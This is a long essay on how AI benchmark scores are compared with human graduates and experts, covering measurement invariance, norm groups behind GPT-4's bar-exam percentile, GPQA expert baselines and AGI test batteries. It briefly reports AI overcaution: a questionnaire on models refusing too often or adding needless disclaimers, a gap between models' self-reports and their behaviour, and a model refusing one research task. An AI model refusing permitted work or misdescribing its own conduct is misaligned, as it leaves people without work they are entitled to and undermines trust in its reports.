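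In another test, models had to judge whether examples they had just produced were valid. Inconsistency averaged .22 on a scale where 1 is random, but ranged from .64 for GPT-4o to .03 for o3-mini, which reasons before answering. These models are now old, and the variation among them is a good reason not to assume that current models fail at the same rates.

The chemistry results fit the idea that models and people misunderstand different things. Test writers often base wrong options on common student mistakes, such as thinking that table salt consists of atoms rather than ions. Zeinfeld and colleagues' experts found that the chatbots avoided this mistake but could not read diagrams that most students could. A model that does not share a student's misunderstanding may easily answer a question designed to catch it, but the correct answer reveals little about the mistakes the model does make.

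### Personality tests and the case for separate tests

Researchers first examined invariance between people and language models in detail on personality questionnaires, which have no right answers. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) compared three models with about a million people who had taken a 50-item questionnaire online. People who agree that they are extraverted usually disagree that they are introverted, but the models often agreed with both. People average close to 0 on a measure of this tendency. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of people, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both scored 1.5.

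The researchers also gave the models short descriptions of people to imitate and had them complete another questionnaire 100 times. In human samples, its items form five groups, including extraversion and agreeableness. No model's answers clearly reproduced these groups, so the questionnaire failed even the configural grade of invariance.

Some newer models do better. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared people's answers with those of models that had received information about them. When the models received only demographic details, two of the four met the configural condition with every item included, and a third met it after the researchers removed one item. For the fourth, Qwen 3.5 Plus, the removed items included eight from the agreeableness and conscientiousness scales, all with the kind of reversed wording that caused problems in 2023. Configural invariance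 does not justify comparing score levels, though, and the usual statistics can overstate how similar two structures are. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) examined 37 models that imitated survey respondents. On one questionnaire, 10 of them matched the human structure no better than chance, even though such matches could count as identical on the standard index.

In their 2026 position paper, Sühr and colleagues extend the argument to ability tests and urge researchers to "stop evaluating AI with human tests". They compare a model's score on a human test to the reading of a heart-rate monitor attached to a robot arm, which may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. Test developers choose and calibrate items using a particular population of people, so they would have to repeat that work for models. The relevant abilities may also differ, since human constructs summarise the behaviour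 of people with bodies and social lives. Sühr and colleagues propose new tests built around the dimensions on which models differ.

The robot analogy is more persuasive for personality than for arithmetic. A robot has no pulse to measure, but a model that solves a new equation has done the task, whatever method it used. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparing people and models on human tests can offer insight into what models can do. They mainly object to treating the scores as measures of a shared trait without evidence, which is a narrower position than the slogan.

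Tests designed for AI also need validating. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) presents a questionnaire about behaviours specific to language models, such as refusing too often or adding unnecessary disclaimers. The 25 models' answers formed five groups with reliabilities of at least .93, but the models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of only .09 with people's ratings of their behaviour. This shows that borrowed human constructs were not the only obstacle to validity, although a questionnaire cannot show whether AI-specific ability tests would fail too. Even if such ability tests worked, they would allow direct comparison with graduates only if graduates also took them.

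### When one of the groups is a single model

The standard test of invariance estimates loadings and intercepts separately in each group, then checks whether they are equal. The loading of an item is:

loading = covariance of the item score and ability / variance of ability

Ability varies among graduates, so researchers can see how an item's score rises with it. A single model with fixed settings has only one level of ability, so the variance in ability and its covariance with the item's score are both zero. The item's loading, which is the covariance divided by the variance, is therefore undefined. Running the model repeatedly does not help, because it adds only chance variation. When Sühr and colleagues gave models the 2023 questionnaire without personas or other ways of creating variation, the answers varied too little for factor analysis.

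Researchers disagree about whether to treat a model as one individual or as a population from which each answer is drawn. Giving a model different personas creates the variation that the analysis needs, but a model pretending to be a weak student may not behave like a weaker model. Researchers can instead study a group of models, but they must then decide which models belong in it, and the result for the group might not hold for a particular model. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) note in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data for which these statistical methods were developed.

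Repeated runs let an evaluator estimate one model's chance of success on each question, which is rarely possible with a person, who would remember the question. Suppose a model correctly answers a question whose difficulty for people is 0 in 92% of runs. Its ability may be 2.5, or its ability may be 1 and the question may be 1.5 units easier for it than for people. More runs would make the 92% more precise but would not show which explanation is right. If the model gives the same answer every time, its success rate is 0% or 100%, and the formula would make ability minus difficulty infinite.

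A more modest check is whether a model's pattern of correct and incorrect answers would be plausible for a person. Suppose two questions have difficulties of −2 and 3 for people. If a person gets exactly one of them right, the logistic model gives odds of e⁵, or about 148 to 1, that it was the easier one, whatever the person's ability. A model that repeatedly solves the harder question in such pairs and fails the easier one is not answering like a person at any level of ability, so its total score should not be converted into a human ability. A plausible pattern would be weaker evidence that the scores are comparable, because it might not reveal an advantage that applied to every question.

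### Comparisons that need less

Invariance can hold for some items even if it fails for others. Psychometricians call this partial invariance, and they can compare groups using only the items that work alike, or let the difficulty of the other items differ between groups. In Zeinfeld and colleagues' chemistry test, 12 of the 22 questions were not flagged. On those 12, students averaged 73% and chatbots 85%, a gap of 12 percentage points, compared with the chatbots' 5-point lead on the full test.

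The comparison that shows the larger lead is not necessarily fairer. Four of the questions it leaves out required test-takers to interpret diagrams, follow subtle wording or carry out long calculations, all of which chemists need to do. If reading diagrams is part of chemistry, the chatbots' failures on them are a real weakness, and removing the questions hides it. If the aim is to measure only knowledge of reactions, the diagrams introduce construct-irrelevant variance.

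Comparing success on a defined task avoids most of these difficulties. If a model clearly outperforms graduates on a large random sample of the questions a publisher needs answered, it will probably do better on the rest too, whether it reasons, recalls facts or does something no person does. Mancoridis and colleagues accept this kind of inference, since their objection is about performance on tasks outside the set the questions came from.

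A comparison can also describe how people's and models' answers differ without claiming that the answers reflect the same trait. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) places models' questionnaire scores on the distribution of scores from 603,322 people, but states that it does not assume measurement invariance or psychological equivalence.

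Neither kind of comparison supports a claim about graduates' broader abilities. Sühr and colleagues warn that a model's advantage over a human sample on one task may not carry over to another.

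## Who the human graduates were and how they were tested

Even if a test measures the same ability in models and people, the human score depends on who took the test and under what conditions. The test-takers might be professors or recent graduates, and they might have had a week with access to a library or only an hour with no reference materials. A model can therefore outperform one group and fall short of another with the same score.

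### What a degree says about ability

A degree shows that someone passed a course of study at one university. Universities mostly set and mark their own exams, so two graduates in the same subject may have met different standards. A degree also guarantees little knowledge of other subjects, so a literature graduate may know less chemistry than a school-leaver who has just taken a chemistry exam. "Graduate level" would be clearer if someone had given the same test to a large, representative sample of graduates and published the spread of their scores.

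The OECD, which runs the PISA tests of schoolchildren, carried out a feasibility study of testing what students know and can do when they graduate, called the Assessment of Higher Education Learning Outcomes (AHELO). It tested about 23,000 students at 249 institutions in 17 countries and regions, according to *Assessment of Higher Education Learning Outcomes AHELO Feasibility Study Report* (Tremblay, Lalancette and Roseveare, 2012). The students worked in 12 languages, and Richardson, in *Beyond feasibility*, describes it as the first international testing on this scale in higher education. HEQCO, the agency that ran Ontario's part of the project, lists three tests in its report *AHELO*, covering generic skills, economics and civil engineering.

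The tests were reasonably reliable overall, according to the OECD's *Assessment of Higher Education Learning Outcomes Feasibility Study Report* (2013). But many items did not work as expected in some countries or languages, much as some chemistry questions work differently for students and chatbots. The written tasks in economics and engineering were so hard that a large proportion of answers scored zero. The written tasks in generic skills came from an American test, and the project's technical advisers judged them too "American" for international use. The engineering test was the only one on which students' scores correlated with how well they said they were doing in their studies.

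The OECD nevertheless concluded that valid and reliable tests across countries were feasible. Its advisers thought the study was sound but badly short of time and money, and they recommended against another such study without more of both.

A full study did not follow, largely for political reasons. In Times Higher Education's *Ahelo will fail to launch, says OECD director*, the OECD's education director, Andreas Schleicher, said that too few governments were willing to take part. Four or five countries were keen, but England's refusal had influenced others, and elite institutions strongly resisted the project. Education International's *AHELO* (2013) reports that this federation of teachers' unions also had serious concerns about the method and about how politicians might use the results.

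AHELO therefore produced no international scale for placing a "typical graduate". It found that scores differed by the highest degree an institution offers but hardly at all by its size, so a sample of graduates from one kind of university may misrepresent graduates in general, even within one country.

### How the norm group sets the percentile

Suppose an AI system and three groups of people take the same professional exam, and the system scores 80. If each group's scores are normally distributed, the system's percentile within a group depends on how many standard deviations 80 is above that group's mean.

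| Norm group | Mean | Standard deviation | Distance of 80 from the mean | Percentile of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 62 | 12 | 1.50 standard deviations | 93rd |
| Graduates | 70 | 10 | 1.00 | 84th |
| Licensed practitioners | 76 | 7 | 0.57 | 72nd |

If the developer said that the system is in the top 7% of people who take the exam, and a professional body said that more than a quarter of its members would beat it, both would be right. The spread within a group matters as well as the mean. If practitioners' scores had a standard deviation of 12 instead of 7, the same score of 80 would be at only the 63rd percentile, because more practitioners would score above it.

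The same model can get very different percentile ranks in different contests. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), a version of its model o1 trained for programming contests ranked at the 49th percentile in the International Olympiad in Informatics, for which countries select their best school students. In simulated contests from Codeforces, a website that anyone can join, it did better than 93% of competitors. The contests also had different problems, so the norm group may not explain the whole gap.

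### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The best-known dispute about a norm group concerns the bar exam, which American law graduates take to qualify as attorneys. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score in roughly the top 10% of test-takers. Researchers at a Stanford legal informatics centre and the legal technology company Casetext had run the test, and Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) also put the result in the 90th percentile.

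The Uniform Bar Exam has a maximum of 400 points, half for 200 multiple-choice questions and half for written work. GPT-4's reported score was 298, with 158 for multiple choice and 140 for writing. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) found no method or source for the percentile in OpenAI's documents. An early draft of the researchers' own paper mentioned a percentile chart "from a recent exam administration" in a footnote. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no such chart, but Illinois used to publish one for a similar exam. Its February 2019 chart puts 300 at the 90th percentile.

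Many people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates in Illinois were repeating the exam. The median February candidate scored about 264 on the Uniform Bar Exam's scale, compared with about 282 in July. Martínez therefore recalculated GPT-4's percentile against three other groups.

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written work |
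|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The July figures come from another Illinois chart. For first-time candidates Martínez had to estimate the distribution of scores. Official data gave him a mean of 287.6, and he assumed that the scores were normally distributed. He then worked out the standard deviation from the pass mark and the pass rate in New York:

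standard deviation = (pass mark − mean) / z

Here z is the number of standard deviations between the mean and the score below which the failing share of candidates falls. The percentiles he reports imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is about 0.3 standard deviations above the mean, which puts it above 62% of first-time candidates.

The last row of the table follows from the one above it. By Martínez's estimate, 31% of first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark, and 62% score below 298. So 31% of candidates pass with a score lower than GPT-4's, out of the 69% who pass at all, and 31 / 69 is 45%. (His abstract gives the 48th percentile instead, but the 45th in his results is what the calculation yields.)

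These figures also suggest that scores vary widely among law graduates. Most first-time candidates have recently finished law school, yet nearly a third of them score below the usual pass mark. About 9% score below 240 and about 7% score above 340, so saying that GPT-4 performed "like a law graduate" could mean any of these scores.

All four comparisons used the same score, and none is correct for every purpose. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* reports Martínez's view that first-time candidates are the most accurate comparison, or those who passed if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with lawyers. The February group is hard to defend for either purpose. Whichever group is used, GPT-4's score of 298 was 28 points above the most common pass mark, so if the score was right, "it would have passed" was a safer headline than "it was in the top 10%".

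Martínez had more confidence in the multiple-choice half of GPT-4's score than in the written half. He repeated the multiple-choice test 50 times with various settings, and GPT-4 answered 75.6% of the questions correctly, close to the original 75.7%. Official graders of the written answers receive training, follow a detailed guide for each essay, and first mark a common set of 30 essays, without knowing who wrote them, until their marks agree. The lawyers who graded GPT-4's answers did not report such training. They compared the answers with examples of good answers from Maryland, but the scores of those examples had not been published. They also did not grade blind at first, though independent lawyers later marked blinded samples. The reported written score of 140, and every percentile based on it, could therefore be too high or too low.

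Even the multiple-choice result depended on how Martínez prompted the model. GPT-4 got 70.9% right, about the 64th percentile of first-time candidates, when it was simply told to answer. It got 79.5%, about the 87th percentile, when it was given worked examples and a carefully written prompt. The second result is arguably the fairer comparison with people who have spent months preparing, because human candidates also do better after practising on past questions.

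Martínez also points out that candidates sit the exam without books, while GPT-4 was trained on so much text that it could effectively take the exam "open-book". This difference is a stronger reason to doubt that the same score means the same legal skill than to call the exam unfair, since candidates also rely on what they have read and remembered.

VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers rejected his conclusion. GPT-4's successors would probably do better against every group in the table, but the same questions about the norm group would apply to them.

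A cleaner way to test written answers is to mix a model's scripts with real students' scripts and have the usual examiners mark them all without knowing which are which. The norm group is then the class that sat the exam, and harsh or lenient marking affects both sides equally. Martínez cites a study by Choi and colleagues that used blind marking to test GPT models on law-school exams. Such a study still compares the model only with that class. Beating the median student at a selective university is a different standard from beating the median student elsewhere, even if both exams have the same title.

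### What human baselines leave out

Thousands of candidates took the bar exam in earnest, but most benchmarks have no such population, so researchers have to recruit people to take them. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic study of how they do this. It uses a checklist of recommendations, drawn from measurement theory and the literature on AI evaluation, to review 115 human baselines. It concludes that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to reliably measure differences between people and AI.

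In a summary for general readers, Wei and colleagues say, for example, that many studies test too few people and that some in effect give the people and the AI systems different tasks. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), drawing on the same review, adds that researchers often recruit whoever is easiest to find and report no uncertainty for the human score.

The number of graduates tested matters even when the researchers choose them well. Suppose graduates' scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the ten graduates in a study average 70. The standard error of that average is 10 / √10, or 3.2 points, so the true average for graduates could plausibly be anywhere from 64 to 76. A system that scores 80 could therefore be anywhere from the 65th to the 95th percentile of graduates. Adding more questions to the test would do little to narrow this range,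 because the uncertainty comes mostly from testing so few people.

The averages can also come from different questions. Suppose a model answers all 1,000 questions in a benchmark and gets 75% right, while people answer only 200 of the shorter ones, because their time is expensive, and average 80%. If the model got 88% on those 200 questions, it beat the people by 8 points there, even though its overall score is lower than theirs. Researchers can avoid this mismatch by giving the model and the people the same questions, or by recalculating the model's score on the questions that people answered.

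Effort is harder to control. If four-fifths of a group try hard and average 80%, while the rest click at random on four-option questions and average 25%, the group's mean is 69%. A system that scored 75% would beat the "average human" but score below the average person who tried. Students in the OECD's feasibility study said they had tried reasonably hard, and effort seemed to affect written tasks more than multiple-choice ones. Paying people for correct answers may help, since a fixed fee gives them no financial reason to spend another ten minutes on a difficult question.

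The time and tools allowed can determine the result of a comparison even when every participant makes an effort. At the Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI's model scored 213 points under the same limits as the contestants, who had ten hours and 50 submissions per problem. When OpenAI raised the model's limit to 10,000 submissions, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. Only the first score is comparable with the contestants' scores, because they were never allowed the extra submissions.

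A mathematics result in the same announcement is harder to judge. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 13.9 out of 15 on a qualifying exam for the national mathematics Olympiad, which would place it among the top 500 American students. To reach that score, the model generated 1,000 solutions to each problem and used a separate scoring program to choose between them. With a single attempt at each problem, it scored 11.1. The system still submitted one answer per problem, as students do, and a student may also try several approaches on scrap paper. The model and the students differ mainly in how much work they did before answering, and people may reasonably disagree about whether that should count.

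*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving people and AI systems the same tasks, instructions, response format and access to tools. That is the right design for comparing abilities under equal conditions. Graduates at work, however, can look things up and ask a colleague. For deciding whether to give work to a system or a graduate, a baseline that lets each use their normal tools may be more relevant, as long as the report describes both conditions.

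Such descriptions are often missing. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, cite Wei and colleagues for the complaint that developers claim results "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were. Their reporting standard, written for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to describe:

- who the people were and how the developer recruited them;
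- how well they did, and how their test differed from the AI system's;
- how the developer got them to perform, which would include time, tools and incentives.

Under the standard, a developer without a human baseline should explain why one would not be suitable or feasible and offer another point of comparison. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could meet it in full after testing just five unmotivated people, though readers would be able to see that from the report.

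### The experts behind GPQA

GPQA, the science benchmark that developers quote most often in claims about "PhD-level" ability, has several human baselines, which writers often confuse. David Rein and colleagues released it in November 2023. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), it has 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts in those fields. Experts who had or were working towards PhDs in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly, although they could use the web freely and spent over 30 minutes on average.

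A post on the website From the New World describes the outsiders as PhD candidates in other fields and quotes the benchmark's creators as calling them "highly skilled and incentivized". On these questions, a doctorate evidently helped a great deal within its own field but very little outside it. Since random guessing gets 25%, the outsiders would have scored 34% if they had known 12% of the answers and guessed the rest. By the same calculation, the experts knew 53%.

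The third figure, 74%, is for the same experts. Rein and colleagues found that many of the experts' errors were mistakes caused by the difficulty of the question, not disagreements about the right answer, and they put expert agreement at 74% after allowing for this. That figure is useful for judging the answer key, but the 65% is the better measure of what experts achieve when nobody corrects them. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* describes the 74% as the experts' accuracy after leaving out questions they considered flawed, which does not match Rein and colleagues' description.

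Most current scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts answered wrongly. This selection method is a sensible way to find hard questions with sound answers, but the original checkers' results cannot serve as a fair baseline for the subset because their answers determined which questions were in it.

For example, suppose experts have a 90% chance of answering half the questions in a collection correctly and a 40% chance on the other half, so their average is 65%. Two checkers will both be right on 81% of the easier questions and 16% of the harder ones. If the creators keep only the questions both checkers answered correctly, the checkers score 100% on that subset by construction. A third expert, who had no part in the selection, would average 82% on it. The rule about non-experts lowers their accuracy on the subset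 below the original 34%.

Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* nevertheless lists the 65% and 34% figures alongside models' scores on Diamond. The AI Index compares models with a higher figure, 81.2% for "expert human validators". If that figure is the Diamond score of the people who helped select its questions, it is probably too high.

In 2024, OpenAI took the better approach of recruiting new experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. They scored just under 70%, according to a press report that Human Progress reprinted. Later citations omit these details. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* gives 69.7% as the expert baseline "from the paper", although that figure matches the result of OpenAI's recruits, not the 65% that the benchmark's creators reported. OpenAI has since cited an "expert baseline of 70%" for GPQA without distinguishing the Diamond subset from the full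 benchmark.

| Human accuracy | Who answered | Questions | Lead of a model that scores 96.3% on Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | Skilled non-experts with web access | GPQA as a whole | 62 points |
| 65% | Experts with a PhD in the field or working towards one | GPQA as a whole | 31 points |
| 69.7% | Experts with PhDs whom OpenAI recruited | Diamond | 27 points |
| 74% | The original experts, allowing for recognised mistakes | GPQA as a whole | 22 points |

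Only the third row compares people and models on the same questions, but OpenAI's announcement does not state how many experts took part, what OpenAI paid them, how long they had or whether they could look things up. The experts' score of 69.7% is consistent with one answer to each of the 198 questions, 138 of them correct. If so, its standard error is 3.3 percentage points, and differences between experts could add to the uncertainty.

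This mattered when o1 became the first model to outscore the experts. It scored 77.3% on a single attempt, a lead of 7.6 points. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 95% interval for that lead runs from about −1 to 16 points, so it could have been due to chance, though a question-by-question comparison might have been more precise. The model scored 92.8% in physics but only 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry, so without physics it would have had no lead over the experts' overall average. Because OpenAI gave no separate results for its physicists, biologists and chemists, the announcement doesn't show whether o1 outperformed the chemists.

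OpenAI said the result meant that o1 was better than someone with a PhD at some problems such a person would be expected to solve, not that it was more capable in all respects.

Current models have a much clearer lead. Artificial Analysis reports 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, or about 191 of the 198 questions, which is 27 points above OpenAI's experts. The same rough calculation as for o1 gives an interval of about 20 to 34 points, so the lead is far too large to be explained by which questions happened to be in the set. A score this high also means that the answer key can contain few errors, unless models have learned the wrong answers along with the right ones, which is possible because the questions have been public since 2023.

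The benchmark is now of little use for comparing the best models with one another. Vals AI has stopped running it on new models, and the top three scores in its *GPQA Diamond*, from 95.45% down to 94.70%, differ by less than two questions. A model's settings can still make a large difference. In UK AI Security Institute tests in December 2025, GPT-5.1 took about two minutes and scored 65.2%, below the expert baseline, while Gemini 3 Pro took 70 minutes and scored 92.9%.

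The experts answered questions in their own fields, so their 70% describes a team of specialists. A single physicist who took the whole test would score much lower. If a third of the questions were in her field, and she matched the experts there and the non-experts elsewhere, she would score (65 + 34 + 34) / 3, or 44%. A model that scores 96% has therefore passed a much higher standard than any one graduate would be likely to reach. However, an employer who needs a chemist usually cares about performance in chemistry, and the overall score does not show how models compare with chemists in that field.

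The post on From the New World argues that GPQA cannot test reasoning, because its creators chose questions that clever people without specialist knowledge fail. The selection favours specialist knowledge, and the large gap between experts and outsiders confirms that such knowledge matters. But a question can require both knowledge and several steps of reasoning, and the experts' mistakes suggest that knowing the field was often not enough. The human results alone can't show how much each contributes.

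### Experts with the same budget as the model

Giving people and AI systems the same test conditions is harder for long tasks than for multiple-choice questions, because a person may need days and expensive equipment. Recent attempts include *AppSci-Bench* (2026), in which AI agents build other AI agents for business tasks. Two people who had not written the task also attempted each one. They could question the same simulated business user as the agent, had a soft limit of four working hours, and were graded by the same procedure. On most tasks the agent did worse than the better of the two people, and on three it beat neither.

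These people could use Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, with Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the agent, so the study compares an AI system working alone with people using AI. This is realistic for an office in 2026, but it cannot show how people would have done without AI. The researchers also averaged three successful attempts by the agent on each task, so the averages may overstate how well it does if some of its attempts fail. With only two people per task, the human results are best read as examples, and the researchers warn against treating a human attempt as a gold standard.

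Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) matched the conditions for people and models more closely in *TasteVal*. Their benchmark measures one part of "research taste", the ability to design experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. A model or a human expert receives a problem in AI research, such as how to train a language model on limited data, and decides which experiments to run. A separate AI agent writes the code and reports the results, so programming skill affects the comparison much less. The agent is not told whether it is working for a person or a model. For people and models alike, each run ends after 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first.

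Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had research experience related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt on each task became the baseline.

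The main measure compares the computing time the expert baseline and the model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 20 hours and the model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically reached the experts' score with less than half the computing time. It refused one of the eight tasks, but scoring everyone on the other seven gives almost the same result.

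Taking the best attempt favours the experts, since the model's result is an average over six runs per task. If three experts tried each task and their results were normally distributed, the best of the three would average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, or about the 80th percentile of such experts. Using the best attempt is a reasonable guard against an expert having a bad week, but it also makes the baseline depend on a few people. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated their interval by resampling tasks and runs, so it probably does not allow for the chance that another 24 experts would have done better or worse.

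Models and experts had equal computing time, but an average run cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, mostly because of the expert's salary. For the price of one expert run, a laboratory could run the model about 32 times and keep the best result, and Jaffe and Sherburn expect that models would do better if the two had equal budgets in money. In the best human runs, the experts first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, though a strong model, lacked this skill and rarely repeated an experiment to check for chance variation.

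The tasks also suited the model's strengths because everyone received a quick and reliable score after each experiment, which real research seldom provides. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and gave models only a vague description of the goal. The multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The experts had worked only on the original versions, so the 0.54 compares a model that could not see its score with people who could. The experts' performance might have fallen just as much without scores.

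## Batteries built to place AI beside educated adults

Most benchmarks get their human baseline late, from whoever is willing to take the test. In some recent proposals, designers instead decide first which people to compare AI systems with and which abilities matter, then look for tasks. This should make a claim such as "graduate level" easier to check, because the designers have to state whose level they mean.

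### The "well-educated adult"

The best-known proposal is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI with the breadth of a human mind. The paper defines it as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides these abilities into ten domains, worth 10 points each, adapted from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies the Woodcock-Johnson battery.

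| Domain | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Everyday facts, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, essays, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing words, sounds or images | 2 | 4 |
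| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quick performance of simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Newer models have overtaken both of these, so the totals are more useful for understanding the battery than for judging today's systems.

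The content plan of *A Definition of AGI* is well grounded in human ability testing. Kevin McGrew, who co-wrote the paper, is also an author of the Woodcock-Johnson, and the plan includes short-term memory and speed, which Ilić and Gignac's 12 benchmarks left out. But the theory behind the plan describes people, and when Ilić and Gignac tested four of its abilities in models, the scores did not separate into those abilities. The ten rows of the table may therefore not be ten separate abilities in a language model.

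The battery is a list of tasks with examples, not a fixed set of questions. Anyone can test a system by hand and use the best tests available at the time. Graders can reword a question or substitute a similar one, which gives some protection against contamination, but two graders can also give the same model different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable. Before reading much into a difference of a few points between two models, researchers should have the same graders score both and check how closely graders agree.

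### Where the pass marks come from

A system earns most of its points for general knowledge by reaching fixed marks. In science, it gets one point for scoring 5, the top mark, on the Advanced Placement (AP) exams in physics, chemistry or biology, and the full two points for doing so in two of those subjects. American school students take AP exams after university-level courses. Hendrycks and colleagues put a 5 at roughly the 80th percentile or better, but that percentile is among students who took the exam, not well-educated adults.

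Other pass marks are based on different groups of people, or on no particular group. Full marks for writing require 4 out of 6 on essay questions from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. The two points for everyday knowledge require more than 85% on PIQA, a benchmark about how physical objects behave, and more than 80% on a benchmark of everyday moral judgements. There is no partial credit, so a grader who applied the rule strictly would give zero to a system that scored 84% on PIQA, the same as one that scored 50%.

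Few graduates would score 100%, because a perfect total requires top marks in two sciences, two kinds of history, two social sciences, calculus, proofreading and musical judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues state that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every dimension, not someone who is well educated in the sense of having a degree. The "well-educated adult" is therefore an ideal, and GPT-5's score of 57% cannot show where it ranked among real graduates. If graduates averaged 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points, GPT-5 would be at the 38th percentile, but if they averaged 75% with the same standard deviation, it would be at the 4th.

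*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a critique of rival definitions of AGI, nevertheless rates this one highly for naming its reference group precisely and comparing systems with population norms. The group is named precisely, but a cut-off from an exam for school students is not a norm for educated adults. The critique is more persuasive when it objects that the definition does not state whether performing well when prompted is enough. A graduate who checks a colleague's figures may notice an error nobody asked about, but a battery of set questions gives no credit for that.

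### What a total hides

Suppose three systems take a battery of ten abilities, each scored from 0 to 1.

| System | Scores | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ten at .70 | .70 | .70 | .70 |
| B | Eight at .80, two at .30 | .70 | .66 | .30 |
| C | Eight at .875, two at 0 | .70 | 0 | 0 |

The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single score of zero makes the mean zero. The ordinary mean is the same for all three systems.

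Which figure to use depends on how jobs combine the abilities. Suppose the scores are chances of success. If each job needs only one ability, and all ten come up equally often, each system will succeed at 70% of jobs, so the mean tells an employer what to expect. If each job needs all ten abilities in turn and fails when any one of them fails, and the steps are independent, A completes .70¹⁰ of jobs, or 2.8%, B completes 1.5% and C completes none. The geometric mean ranks the systems in the same order because it is the tenth root of the chance of completing such a job.

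Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a form of amnesia because it scored zero on long-term memory storage. They recommend publishing the score for each ability as well as the total. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which fits badly with adding up the points.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the sum with a family of averages:

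AGIₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary mean. As p falls, low scores count for more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7% and GPT-5 a score of 24%.

These figures depend heavily on how the formula treats a zero. GPT-5 scored zero on storage, so its geometric mean should also be zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number and reports a geometric mean of 16%. With the domain scores in the table above, replacing the zero with one in a million gives 15%, but replacing it with 1% gives 39%. The test results give no reason to prefer either number. A small real improvement would also raise the geometric mean sharply. If GPT-5 had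 earned 3 of the 10 points for storage, its ordinary mean would have risen from 57% to 60%, and its geometric mean from 15% to 54%.

As outside support, Fourati points out that 24% is closer than 57% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. GPT-4's 7% is similarly close to its 6% on a hard set of reasoning tasks. This is weak evidence because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average over ten domains are on different scales, so two near-matches could easily be coincidence.

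Fourati assumes that a system that fails completely in an essential faculty is not general, whatever its other strengths. Whether this holds for people depends on which faculties are essential. A deaf graduate might score zero on auditory processing, which would make her geometric mean and minimum both zero, but this wouldn't mean she lacked a graduate's abilities. Long-term storage is different, because someone who retained nothing new could not have completed a degree. So it is reasonable for a zero in some domains to reduce the overall score to zero, but plainly wrong in others, and a formula that treats all ten domains alike can't account for this difference.

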